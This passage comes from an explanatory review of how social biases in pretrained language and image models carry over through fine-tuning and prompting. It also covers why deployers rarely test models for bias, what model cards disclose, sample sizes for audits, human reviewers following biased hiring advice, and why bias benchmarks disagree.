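which always points along $x_i$ itself. Suppose some feature $v$ is absent from all the new examples, in the sense that $v\cdot x_i=0$ for each of them. Then no step can alter $w\cdot v$, and the classifier reacts to that feature exactly as it did before. With fewer examples than there are dimensions in the input, such directions must exist. It is the same reason that training on invoices need not change a model's pronoun for nurses.

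The researchers then planted a bias in a real image classifier. They added a small yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and pretrained a model on the altered collection. They then fine-tuned it on other collections, none of which contained the square. When they pasted the square onto test images, the model misclassified some that it had previously got right, and it did so more often than a model with clean pretraining. The effect was larger when they fine-tuned only the last layer than when they fine-tuned the whole network. The number of dog photographs with the square made no clear difference.

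A yellow square is an artificial bias, so the researchers also tested a bias about people. They pretrained a classifier to tell old faces from young ones on 10,000 photographs of celebrities, in which 80% of the old faces were men and 80% of the young faces were women. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 photographs of women, half of them old and half young. The fine-tuned classifier still tended to call men old and women young. Adding equal numbers of old and young men to the fine-tuning data did not solve the problem. The classifier pretrained on biased photographs remained more sensitive to gender than one pretrained on balanced photographs, whether the researchers retrained the last layer or the whole network.

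Biases that no one planted can also persist after fine-tuning. A model pretrained on the ordinary ImageNet associated a chain-like pattern with chain-link fences. After it was fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a set of small images whose ten classes don't include fences, the pattern still pushed the model's answers towards one class. A model trained only on CIFAR-10 showed no such effect.

The image experiments by Salman and colleagues show that a pretrained bias can survive fine-tuning on data that do not teach it, while the biography experiment by Steed and colleagues shows that removing a pretrained bias achieves little if the fine-tuning data teach the same bias. These findings appear to conflict, but both can be true of the same model. The image results may not apply to all networks. Most of them come from one small network, ResNet-18, and the yellow square had less effect on other standard networks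 when the researchers retrained the whole network.

### Political text and the detection of hate speech

An experiment with RoBERTa shows that text classifiers can also inherit political bias. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued RoBERTa's pretraining separately on four collections of about the same size: left-leaning news, right-leaning news, left-leaning Reddit forums and right-leaning Reddit forums. They filtered out text that a classifier rated as hateful. They then fine-tuned all four models on the same task data with the same settings, so any systematic difference between the models had to come from the partisan text.

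The extra pretraining changed the models' answers to a questionnaire about politics. On a scale of social values from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative), pretraining on left-leaning Reddit moved RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03, though most of the other shifts were small. The effect on the tasks was even smaller. The original RoBERTa detected false political claims with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on true and false claims) of 88.8%. Its balanced accuracy was 88.6% after pretraining on left-leaning news, 87.8% after left-leaning Reddit, 86.5% after right-leaning news and 86.0% after right-leaning Reddit.

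On one of the hate-speech datasets, the four models were within half a point of each other overall. They differed more by the group under attack. The table gives their scores for six of the ten groups:

| Extra pretraining text | Black people | LGBTQ+ people | Women | Christians | Men | White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 89.9 | 90.2 | 86.8 | 87.8 | 85.6 | 86.2 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.8 | 90.0 | 87.4 | 87.7 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
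| Right-leaning news | 88.8 | 88.9 | 86.4 | 89.6 | 86.9 | 86.4 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.0 | 88.4 | 86.0 | 87.7 | 83.7 | 86.9 |

Both left-leaning models were better than both right-leaning ones at recognising hatred of Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, and slightly worse at recognising hatred of White people. Feng and colleagues also describe right-leaning models as better at recognising hatred of men. That was true of the model trained on right-leaning news, but the one trained on right-leaning Reddit had the worst score of all for men. The training collections also differ in topic and style, and many of the gaps are only a point or two, so some may not reflect political leaning.

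The size of these effects helps reconcile them with the toxicity results of Steed and colleagues, who used the same kind of model for a similar task. Across all ten groups, the scores of the model trained on left-leaning news and the one trained on right-leaning Reddit correlate at 0.91, because both are good at recognising hatred of Asian people and poor at recognising hatred of men. By the standard of the biography experiment, that correlation would count as almost no change. Yet the Reddit model is nearly two points worse at recognising hatred of Black and LGBTQ+ people, a difference that affects many posts on a large platform.

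The interventions also differed. Noise and random weights destroy much of what a model has learned, and debiasing removes one component of it, whereas Feng and colleagues added training text about the subjects of the task just before fine-tuning. Their experiment is good evidence that the text a model is trained on can affect a later task, but it may overstate the effect of similar text scattered through an ordinary pretraining corpus.

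### Prompting a model whose weights stay the same

All these experiments involve further training, but a user who only writes a prompt changes no weights. Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether biases carry over in that case. They studied Llama 3 (8B and 70B), Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B, mostly in instruction-tuned versions.

The task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The test set, WinoBias, has 3,160 sentences, each with two occupations, one held mostly by men and one held mostly by women. In half the sentences, the grammar determines the answer. In "The mechanic thanked the receptionist and gave her a key", the pronoun must refer to the receptionist. The other half are ambiguous, as in "The mechanic called the receptionist because she was late", and a fair model's answer should not depend on the pronoun's gender.

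Earlier studies had mostly measured bias in the model with one kind of score and bias on the task with another, which could by itself produce weak correlations between the two. Sivakumar and colleagues used the same score, selection bias, for both. For each occupation, it is the percentage of times the model picks that occupation when the pronoun is male, minus the percentage when it is female. If a model picks "mechanic" for 80% of the male pronouns and 30% of the female ones, the score is +50. The aggregate score is the average of these differences over 40 occupations, ignoring their signs. The researchers computed it from the model's next-word probabilities, which they treat as the intrinsic bias, and again from its answers to multiple-choice questions, given either instructions alone (zero-shot) or instructions with three worked examples (few-shot).

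In all four models, the occupations' scores before and after prompting correlated at 0.94 or more. The correlations for Llama 3 8B stayed at 0.90 or above with 20 to 100 examples in the prompt, some following the stereotypes and some contradicting them. Asking the model to reason step by step before answering produced a correlation of 0.98.

The evidence for other kinds of bias comes from a question-answering test on Llama 3 8B only. The zero-shot correlations were 0.99 for socio-economic status, 0.98 for age, 0.81 for physical appearance and 0.69 for religion, but only 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality. The result for age is weaker evidence than it looks because it compares just two categories, old and not old, over five repeated runs. With two categories, the correlation will be close to 1 whenever the model ranks them the same way both times and its answers vary little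 between runs.

The high figures for gender are also partly due to the study's design. Both measurements used the same sentences and the same weights, and differed mainly in how the researchers posed the question. This makes the comparison fair, but it also makes bias much more likely to transfer than when a model goes from guessing pronouns to sorting biographies. The finding is best understood as evidence that a prompt does not give a model a new set of associations.

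A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction and the sentence itself, so the stereotype can hardly come from task data. The gender skew in the answers must therefore come mostly from the model's weights, although Sivakumar and colleagues make no causal claim. To find out whether pretraining or instruction tuning put it there, they compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral and Falcon. The intrinsic scores of the two versions correlated at 0.99 and 0.98, which points to pretraining.

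They also replaced the outputs of Mistral's ten most biased attention heads with average values, which reduced the aggregate intrinsic bias from 34% to 27%. This shows that those heads contribute to the bias, but the test did not cover the prompted task.

### The pattern of a bias and its size

A correlation shows whether the same occupations lean the same way, not how far they lean. Suppose a model's selection bias is +50 for mechanics, +20 for guards and −60 for nurses, and a prompt halves each of them to +25, +10 and −30. The Pearson correlation between the old scores $x$ and the new scores $y$ is

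$$\rho=\frac{\text{cov}(x,y)}{\sigma_x\,\sigma_y}.$$

With $y=x/2$, the covariance in the numerator and the standard deviation $\sigma_y$ in the denominator are both half what they would be if $y$ equalled $x$, so $\rho$ is exactly 1. It would still be 1 if the prompt had cut every bias by 99%, although hardly anyone would then notice the stereotype.

Figures from Sivakumar and colleagues show that something similar happened in Llama 3 70B. The Mistral row is for the base version.

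| Model | Intrinsic bias | Zero-shot bias | Few-shot bias | Correlation (intrinsic and zero-shot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.87% | 27.79% | 25.72% | 0.98 |
| Llama 3 70B | 21.96% | 9.88% | 11.18% | 0.94 |
| Falcon 40B | 29.46% | 28.23% | 27.07% | 0.97 |
| Mistral 7B | 40.87% | 29.09% | 23.48% | 0.98 |

Zero-shot prompting cut the average bias of Llama 3 70B by more than half, while Falcon's hardly changed. The correlations for the two models are nearly the same, so they don't show this difference. Transfer was strong in both models if it means that the pattern of bias carries over, but much weaker in Llama 3 70B if it means that the harm does. A deployer needs the average bias to estimate how many people a system would misjudge, and the pattern to know which people.

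The correlations of 0.93 and 0.96 in the biography experiment also describe the pattern of bias, and on their own would be compatible with a large change in its size. The unchanged figure for surgeons is better evidence that debiasing the pretrained model had not helped.

A prompt can reduce a model's bias considerably while leaving the pattern of bias across occupations largely intact. Sivakumar and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B a prompt with 100 examples that contradicted the stereotypes, mostly about the occupations where it was most biased. The average bias fell from 27.8% to 15.1%, and some strongly stereotyped occupations reversed direction in sentences with a clear answer, but the overall correlation with the model's original biases was still 0.91. Prompts that explicitly stated the opposite of a stereotype reversed the pattern, but only in some of the models.

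### Conditions that favour transfer

The amount of task data has the clearest experimental support, though the experiments used images. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) pretrained one network to tell men from women and three others to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces respectively. They fine-tuned each on photographs of celebrities to recognise 11 other attributes, and measured bias as the difference in false positives between women and men. With 1,024 photographs, starting from the gender network made no difference for seven attributes but increased bias for the other four (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes).

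With more photographs, the gender network and a comparison network became equally biased, at around 512 photographs for earrings and around 4,096 for bags under the eyes. Inheritance was also more likely when the attribute was closely correlated with gender in the task data, and when it was harder to see than gender. *From Global to Local* (2025), a study of the image-and-text model CLIP, similarly summarises earlier work on vision as showing that pretrained bias affects the task only if the fine-tuning data are scarce or themselves biased.

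Nobody has established comparable thresholds for language models, and these numbers should not be applied to text. But there is good evidence that fine-tuning can override a pretrained bias if the new text addresses the subject directly. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had models complete sentences that began "We are" or "They are". They then fine-tuned three families of models on political posts from Twitter. The odds of a negative sentence were 1.8 times as high for "They are" as for "We are" before fine-tuning, and 6.5 times as high afterwards. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on the same posts without the positive sentences about "us" and the negative ones about "them", its biases were similar to or lower than the original model's. A pretrained bias is therefore most likely to persist when there are few task data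 or they don't address its subject.

Biases in image models are also more likely to transfer when the pretrained weights are frozen. When Salman and colleagues spread the yellow square evenly across all the classes of the new data, retraining the whole network removed the planted bias, but retraining only the last layer did not. Wang and Russakovsky always retrained every layer, and they think this is probably why they found biases easier to correct. It can't be the whole explanation, because the classifier of old and young faces kept some of its gender bias even after full retraining on balanced photographs.

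The rule that frozen weights favour transfer can fail in text. For *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) took short Wikipedia biographies, replaced the names with ones typical of another country, and had fine-tuned models summarise the results. When they renamed a French sprinter Naoki Tsukahara, the language model BART wrote that he was born in Tokyo to a Japanese father. BART invented a nationality to match the name in 27.1% of its summaries for Asian names, compared with 2.8% for American names. When the researchers trained only a small number of parameters instead of the full model, the figure for Asian names fell to 12.8%. One possible reason is that the news summaries used for fine-tuning often contain facts absent from the article, and full fine-tuning teaches a model more of that habit. The rule is therefore established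 for planted biases in images but is only an inference for language models, where the extreme case is prompting, which leaves all the weights frozen.

Models are more likely to use a stereotype when the input is ambiguous. In the pronoun task, Llama 3 8B had a zero-shot bias of 48.7% on ambiguous sentences and 7.3% on those with a clear answer. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 17.1% and 2.7%. Sivakumar and colleagues used the same models and prompts for both kinds of sentence, so they have shown this directly for pronouns. It also fits the finding about images that biases are more likely to carry over when an attribute is hard to see. It is reasonable to infer that an applicant with a thin CV would face more stereotyping than one with a detailed CV, but these studies did not test this.

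The evidence on open-ended output comes from the summaries, in which a second model, PEGASUS, invented a matching nationality for only 4.6% of the biographies with Asian names. PEGASUS copied about eight and a half consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) at a time from the article, whereas BART copied about two. A model that mostly copies has few chances to add details that aren't in the article. However, PEGASUS also had weaker associations between names and nationalities to begin with. It completed "[Name] is a citizen of" with the expected country for 44% of the Asian names, compared with 71% for BART.

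Ladhak and colleagues made a better comparison by keeping the pretrained model the same and changing the fine-tuning data. When they fine-tuned BART on two other collections of news, which teach it to copy more, it invented fewer nationalities. Those collections were also less noisy, so copying may not explain the whole drop. In every version, BART still invented nationalities most often for the countries whose names it had recognised best before fine-tuning, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. The fine-tuning data changed how often the bias appeared much more than whom it affected. These results support the link between free writing and transfer for summaries, with some doubt about the cause, but the link is an inference for other kinds of writing.

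Much current use of assistants meets several of these conditions at once. A company that prompts a model to summarise job applications supplies no training data and does not change the model's weights. The applications will often be vague, and the model writes its summary freely. The 2022 biography classifier was nearly the opposite. It was trained on hundreds of thousands of examples, training could change all its weights, and it could answer only with one of 28 occupations. Its results are therefore a poor guide to what the company should expect. But the experiments varied these conditions separately, and mostly in small models, so how strongly they combine in a current assistant has to be inferred.

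## Why developers and users rarely examine the model

A company that uses an AI assistant to summarise job applications may be passing on biases that nobody there has looked for. Black-box use means relying on a model's answers without examining its training data, its internals or how it treats different groups. Some companies use a model this way because the provider keeps the data and weights secret. Others could examine the model, or at least test it, but don't. More disclosure would mainly help companies that want to examine the model but can't.

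### What outsiders cannot see

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their main model. It gave one point for each of 100 indicators, such as whether the company discloses the size of its training data. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored highest, with 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each.

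The companies disclosed least about the resources that go into a model, including its training data. Half of them scored six points or fewer on the 34 indicators about these resources. Mistral and Midjourney scored zero, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI scored at most three each. Nine companies named the supplier of their computing power, the only one of the 34 indicators that a large majority satisfied.

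Developers can often download a model's weights without being able to see its training data. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all publish weights, but they averaged only 30 points on the whole index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports an analysis of 16 notable open releases, none of which included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A few organisations do release a model's weights, data and training code. The Allen Institute has done so with OLMo, and Mozilla mentions a Swiss public consortium that did the same.

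The average index score fell sharply from 58 in 2024, partly because the test was harder and companies cooperated less. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, only nine were unchanged, and Wan and colleagues had made several of the others stricter. Seven companies submitted their own reports, down from 14 the year before, and the researchers compiled the other six reports from public sources. Some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its computing and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

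The index measures disclosure, so IBM's 95 points are not evidence that its model treats groups alike. Most deployers also may not be able to learn much from the training data. Raman and colleagues do not ask providers to disclose it, partly because researchers don't yet know how to interpret it for this purpose. The experiments with different pretraining corpora support their caution, since even removing Reddit text had mixed effects on stereotype scores.

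A deployer can test how a model behaves without seeing its data or weights. Bai and colleagues found stereotypes in GPT-4 using only its answers. Secrecy makes it hard to trace a bias to its source or remove it from the weights, but a deployer can still find out whether the model treats two groups differently. Secrecy is therefore only part of the reason people rarely check models for bias.

### How engineers choose a model

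Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, interviewed 12 people who had each published between 4 and 2,500 models on Hugging Face. The interviewees described similar routines, in which they first decide whether an existing model would suit the task, then choose a candidate, test it and deploy it. Almost all stressed popularity. One said that a model with "lots of downloads" could be a good starting point, and another that popularity can indicate quality. They also commonly chose models from companies such as Google and Meta, reasoning that "the datasets are carefully cleaned". That reasoning is weak, because BERT learned its stereotypes about women's jobs from Wikipedia and books.

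These engineers download several models, fine-tune them, and compare the results on their own task rather than relying on reputation alone. They talked about accuracy, speed, size and ease of use, but very little about whether a model works equally well for different groups. This is weak evidence that they ignore bias, because the researchers built the interviews around other themes, such as maintenance and whether published results can be reproduced. One participant did bring up a chatbot that someone had trained on a racist forum. The 12 participants were also unusually active contributors, and less experienced users may well check less.

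A model's popularity is a poor guide even to its accuracy. In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) tested the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face that classify text as positive, negative or neutral. They used tweets, Amazon reviews and financial news, and measured performance by the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and missed cases. The rank correlation between downloads and performance was at most 0.27. When they fine-tuned every model on the task first, the correlation became slightly negative for all but the hardest examples. On 1,000 newly labelled Reddit comments, the correlation was again 0.27.

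These correlations probably understate how sensibly people choose. The 100 most popular models account for over 99.99% of the downloads, so the other 400 in the ranking have hardly any users. One of the study's main examples of a popular model that performs badly is a German classifier, which ranked 12th in downloads and 266th on a set of English tweets. Its users presumably have German text to classify. The study is good evidence that download counts do not show whether a model suits a particular task, but not that most people pick bad models.

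Kadasi and colleagues did not measure bias, and a model can be accurate overall while failing a minority. Suppose a classifier is right 92% of the time for a group that makes up nine-tenths of its users, and 72% of the time for everyone else. Its overall accuracy is

$$0.9\times 0.92+0.1\times 0.72=0.90.$$

An engineer who compares models by overall accuracy might choose this one, at 90%, over one that scores 89% for both groups.

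### What model cards tell users

The obvious place to look for a known bias is the model card, a short document that describes a model's training, intended uses and limitations. Hugging Face's template has a section for bias, risks and limitations, but filling it in is optional. In 2022, Jiang and colleagues found that the ninth most downloaded model on the site, a relative of BERT with 6.9 million downloads a month, had no card. Ten of their 12 interviewees complained of missing details, and nine said that models often perform differently from what their authors claim.

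Three studies have counted how many model cards mention bias. *How do Hugging Face Models Document Datasets, Bias, and Licenses?* (Pepe, Nardone and colleagues, 2024) covers the cards of 389 models, chiefly the most downloaded for each type of task. Kadasi and colleagues read the cards of their 500 sentiment models. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) covers 100 cards for many types of model.

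| Study | Cards | Share that address bias |
|---|---|---|
| Pepe and colleagues | 389 popular models, February 2023 | 18% |
| Kadasi and colleagues | 500 sentiment models, August 2024 | 4% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 varied models, late 2025 | about 60% |

The differences don't show a trend, because the studies used different samples and standards. Pepe and colleagues included 62 models that learn by trial and error in simulated environments. None of these models had a statement about bias, compared with 22% of the 249 language models in the same study. Mamirov and colleagues counted a card even if it contained only a general remark about bias, and found that the cards often treated bias superficially, but over 90% of those cards covered the model's architecture and its results on standard tests.

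The 4% figure also overstates the problem for the typical user because it counts models, not downloads. Kadasi and colleagues found that more popular models tend to have fuller cards (a rank correlation of 0.62). Dataset tags similarly understate how many models describe their training data. Only 14% of the 159,132 models that Pepe and colleagues surveyed had a tag naming a training dataset, but 58% of the 389 cards they read included some description of the data.

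A good model card can show a deployer exactly what to test. For example, the card for one popular sentiment classifier, a smaller relative of BERT, reports that the model gives the sentence "This film was filmed in COUNTRY" a 0.89 probability of being positive when the country is France and 0.08 when it is Afghanistan. A company that sorts customer reviews could repeat this test with the countries its customers mention. The card for Google's Flan-T5-XL is less useful, but it openly discloses that nobody had assessed the fine-tuning text for existing biases.

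Even when the information is available, many users may not read it. Pepe and colleagues found 707 cases in which an open-source project with a permissive licence used a Hugging Face model with a restrictive one. Some of these may not be violations, because lawyers and courts may interpret the licences differently. But a licence is usually a one-word label on the model's page, so people who overlook it are unlikely to have studied a paragraph about bias. This is an inference, because nobody in these studies asked the projects' developers what they had read.

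Mamirov and colleagues suggest several reasons why model cards leave out information. Good documentation takes time, can reveal commercial secrets, and requires cooperation between teams that usually work separately. Developers also face several competing templates and few consequences for omissions. The 100 cards had 97 different headings for information about how to use a model, which supports the point about templates. The other reasons are plausible, but Mamirov and colleagues did not test them. Jiang and colleagues add that cards sometimes omit a property because their authors haven't measured it.

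Large developers publish much longer documents, but these may still contain little about bias. Mamirov and colleagues scored xAI's documentation at about 80%, while Wan and colleagues gave the company 14 points out of 100. The scores differ mainly because the two groups looked for different things. Mamirov and colleagues gave 45% of the marks to safety tests and severe risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and only 15% to training data. Tests of fairness and bias were worth 3%, so a developer could omit them and still score 97%.

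### Whose job it is to check

A provider knows how it trained its model but not how every customer will use it, while a deployer knows the use but not the training. Each therefore has reason to think the other is better placed to look for bias, so the check may never happen.

Raman and colleagues propose dividing the work between providers and deployers according to what each knows. Providers should name the deployers they supply and research the effects of their training decisions. If they can't afford the research, they should publish enough for outsiders to do it. Deployers should disclose which social groups their users belong to, what people use the system for, and how it stores and personalises their conversations. They should also test the system before and after launch, with real and artificial data, and let outsiders test it too.

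For a hiring system, this could mean running past applications through it before launch, then commissioning an outside audit. A provider's standard tests can't replace such checks, because the harm depends on how the output is used. Speech recognition systems, for example, make more errors with African American English. A speaker can repeat a failed voice search, but errors in a courtroom may enter the official record and affect the verdict.

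This division may let providers use "we can't foresee every use" as an excuse, even though any provider of a general-purpose assistant can predict that customers will give it CVs. Raman and colleagues say they do not mean to absolve providers, who often have the most resources and control. They say providers should fix glaring problems, such as a dataset in which every depiction of a group is offensive. Some tests are also possible only for the company that runs the service. For example, OpenAI used internal data unavailable to outsiders to compare its chatbot's responses to users from different backgrounds.

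The proposed duties of deployers also have drawbacks. To compare groups, a company needs to know who belongs to them, and collecting that information can put people such as non-citizens at greater risk of surveillance. Heavy requirements would be hardest on small firms, so Raman and colleagues want the duties to grow with a company's resources and the possible harm. They base their argument on how the market works rather than on interviews with developers, so they can explain why each side might leave the job to the other but not how often this happens.

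The European Union's AI Act divides legal duties similarly. Providers of general-purpose models must document them for the companies that build on them and publish a summary of the training content. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use, so a company that sells a hiring tool has further duties, even if another company made the model inside it. The data used to develop the tool must be "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. Lawmakers first proposed requiring error-free data, but no general-purpose corpus could meet that standard. An employer that uses the tool must follow its instructions, monitor how it works and assign competent people to oversee it.

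The Act's high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. Employers therefore need to check the current timetable before assuming that a vendor has met these duties. Raman and colleagues also criticise the rules for paying too little attention to bias. The Act's criteria for high-risk systems emphasise health and safety, and the accompanying code of practice for general-purpose models prioritises serious incidents over the combined effect of many slightly biased outputs.

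### Why a single answer does not reveal a bias

A company could use a biased system every day without noticing the bias. Suppose a hiring tool shortlists 50% of the men who apply and 45% of the women. Nobody could detect the bias from a single rejection, because half the men are rejected too. The company would have to compare the two rates, and it would need a large number of applicants to measure a five-point difference reliably.

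Say the company wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rates are equal, and an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. For true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of applicants it needs from each group is approximately

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With rates of 0.50 and 0.45, the calculation is

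$$n=\frac{7.84\times(0.25+0.2475)}{0.0025}\approx 1{,}560,$$

so the company needs about 3,120 applicants in all. Because the gap is squared in the denominator, small gaps are much harder to detect than large ones:

| Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Applicants needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 1,560 |
| 50% | 40% | 385 |
| 50% | 30% | 90 |

A firm with 100 male and 100 female applicants would have only about an 11% chance of detecting the five-point gap. In about a quarter of such samples, the women would do at least as well as the men, so a manager who glanced at the figures might conclude that the tool was fair.

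Even a gap in a large sample does not prove that the tool is biased, because the men and women who applied may have had different qualifications. A correspondence audit avoids this problem, because the company submits each CV under both a man's name and a woman's. If the woman's name turns acceptance into rejection for a share $b$ of the CVs, and rejection into acceptance for a share $c$, the number of CVs needed is approximately

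$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{b+c}+0.84\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2}\right)^2}{(b-c)^2}.$$

With $b=0.07$ and $c=0.02$, the gap is again five points, but 280 CVs are enough. An employee could run them through most systems in an afternoon, without access to the weights. The sample-size problem explains why ordinary use doesn't reveal a bias, but it is not a good excuse for not testing. Such a test only covers the cue that the company changes, so one based on names would miss the dialect bias that Törnberg found.

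Rejected applicants have even less evidence, since each sees only one decision. Raman and colleagues point out that this weakens schemes in which users report harmful outputs. These schemes catch insults well because the recipient knows something went wrong. But a woman who would have been shortlisted under a man's name has no way of knowing that, so she has nothing to report.

### Whether human reviewers catch the bias

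Many employers rely on a person to check an AI hiring tool's recommendations. Kyra Wilson, who led an experiment on such reviewers, cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using these tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. This safeguard works only if the reviewer notices biased recommendations or decides independently of them.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this with 528 people. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), each participant received a job description and the names and CVs of five candidates. Two were white men, two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men, and the fifth was unqualified and included to disguise the study's purpose. Some participants chose without AI advice, while others received recommendations that were neutral or favoured one racial group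 to varying degrees.

HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, a trade press report, says that participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they received neutral AI advice or none. Moderately biased advice shifted their choices toward the group it favoured. When the bias was severe, they chose the candidates the AI favoured about 90% of the time. The advice had this effect whether it favoured white or non-white candidates, so participants' own racial preferences can't easily explain it.

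The 90% figure doesn't show whether participants failed to notice the bias or noticed it and followed the advice anyway. Wilson says people accepted the AI's biases unless the biases were obvious. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* goes further, concluding that people can't adequately identify and correct such biases. Wilson and colleagues also found that even people who considered the recommendations poor or unimportant could be swayed by them in some circumstances.

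The experiment may overstate how much advice matters when one applicant is clearly the best. Participants had four plausible candidates, so some may have used the AI's recommendation to break a tie, which is reasonable if they had no cause to distrust it. But real shortlists often contain several people of similar merit, and a small bias can do the most damage when candidates are tied. All the candidates were men, so the results apply to race and not directly to gender. The results are still good evidence that a reviewer who sees a few candidates at a time won't reliably correct a bias.

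This is a problem for laws that treat human review as a safeguard. *BiasLab* (2026) describes New York City's Local Law 144, which bans automated tools for hiring and promotion unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias and the results are public. Raman and colleagues note that the law exempted tools with human oversight. If reviewers mostly follow the recommendations, the exempted tools need an audit as much as the others do.

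Asking a model for its opinion does not replace testing it. *BiasLab* found that every model it examined gave answers favouring AI-assisted hiring, and it warns employers not to rely on a model's judgement about whether to use AI in recruitment.

### When it is reasonable to rely on the provider

There is good evidence that people often treat language models as black boxes when it comes to training data. Most of the largest developers disclose very little about their data, so nearly everyone who uses their models has to accept the data unseen. There is less direct evidence about whether users test models for bias. Model cards often lack useful information about bias, and engineers say they choose models by popularity and performance. But in these studies, researchers didn't ask a representative sample of deployers whether they had compared results across groups. It is reasonable to infer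 that most haven't, especially among small firms, but nobody has measured how many.

Some deployers don't need to do their own tests. A manufacturer that uses a model to translate its equipment manuals isn't using it to make decisions about people, and its technicians will notice most serious mistakes. It can reasonably rely on the provider's general checks, just as it relies on the maker of its spreadsheet software. A company that uses a model to rank job applicants could do much more harm, and the model's mistakes are almost invisible.

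Such a company could still rely on someone else's test if it covered the same version of the model, a similar task, and similar applicants, and if the published method were detailed enough for an outsider to repeat. These conditions are hard to meet. Wan and colleagues found that companies often publish test results without enough information to reproduce them, and Mamirov and colleagues found that developers rarely update their documents after major changes to a model. If the company has fine-tuned the model, as Hu and colleagues did with political tweets, the provider's results may no longer apply. The company would learn more about its own system by testing it with a few hundred paired CVs than by reading the provider's card.

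## Why bias measurements disagree

How a model ranks on bias depends heavily on the test. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of ten bias tests on the same ten models. Mistral Large had the strongest bias of all on a pronoun test and no net bias on a hiring test, so a company choosing a model for its hiring tool could reject or choose it depending on which score it saw. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) points out that Google and Anthropic both presented a lower score on a single test, the BBQ question-answering test of stereotypes, as an improvement over their earlier models.

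### How a benchmark scores a sentence pair

StereoSet contains the sentence "The Iranian man might be a terrorist individual" and a second version with "hardworking" in place of "terrorist". Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, use this pair to explain the scoring. For a model like BERT, a tester hides each word in turn and adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the correct ones:

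$$\text{PLL}(s)=\sum_i \log P(w_i\mid \text{the other words of } s).$$

The sentence with the higher total wins, and the score is the percentage of pairs in which the stereotyped sentence wins.

Suppose the model gives "terrorist" a probability of 0.2% and "hardworking" 0.1%, and the other words are equally likely in both sentences. The test counts this as a preference for the stereotyped sentence, and would do so even if the gap were tiny. The comparison also has no control group. "Hardworking individual" is a more ordinary phrase than "terrorist individual", so a model might give the harmless sentence a higher probability because of its wording and look unbiased on this pair, even if it rates "terrorist" as ten times as likely for an Iranian as for a Norwegian.

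According to *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, CrowS-Pairs uses a different rule, which adds up scores only for the words the two sentences share. Applied to the Iranian pair, that rule would compare how well "terrorist" and "hardworking" each predict the rest of the sentence. The same model could therefore favour the stereotype under one rule and not the other.

Some tests use a model's top guesses instead. One of them, DisCo, keeps the three most likely words for each gender and counts how many differ, while a later variant keeps only words with a probability above 10%. For cased BERT's job guesses, DisCo would compare the top three jobs for the woman with the top three for the man. The variant would keep nurse and waitress for the woman but no jobs for the man, because his most likely job, lawyer, has a probability of only 4.8%.

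Tests that compare internal vectors also require the tester to choose which vectors to use, because BERT produces one for every word at every layer. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* finds that results depend heavily on this choice, as well as on the template sentences and word lists, and recommends avoiding such tests.

Word lists can also fail in translation. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) examined a Spanish version of the association test for word vectors. Nearly all its science and art words were grammatically feminine, such as *ciencia* and *novela*. Words that share a grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors, so the test partly measured grammar.

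The results of bias tests that score generated text depend on the generation settings. Cao and colleagues had GPT-2 continue five prompts 100 times each. A sentiment classifier rated 4.6% of the continuations as negative at a temperature of 0.5 and 15.6% at a temperature of 1. Random seeds and training recipes also change benchmark scores by several points, so a small gap between two models may not reflect a real difference in bias.

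### Scores in the model and on the task

Much early research tried to remove bias from word vectors in the hope of making applications fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues knew of no study confirming that less biased vectors lead to fairer applications, so they tested it. They trained English and Spanish word vectors with two algorithms, then made some sets less stereotyped and others more so. They used the vectors in hate speech detection systems for both languages and in an English system that works out whom a pronoun refers to.

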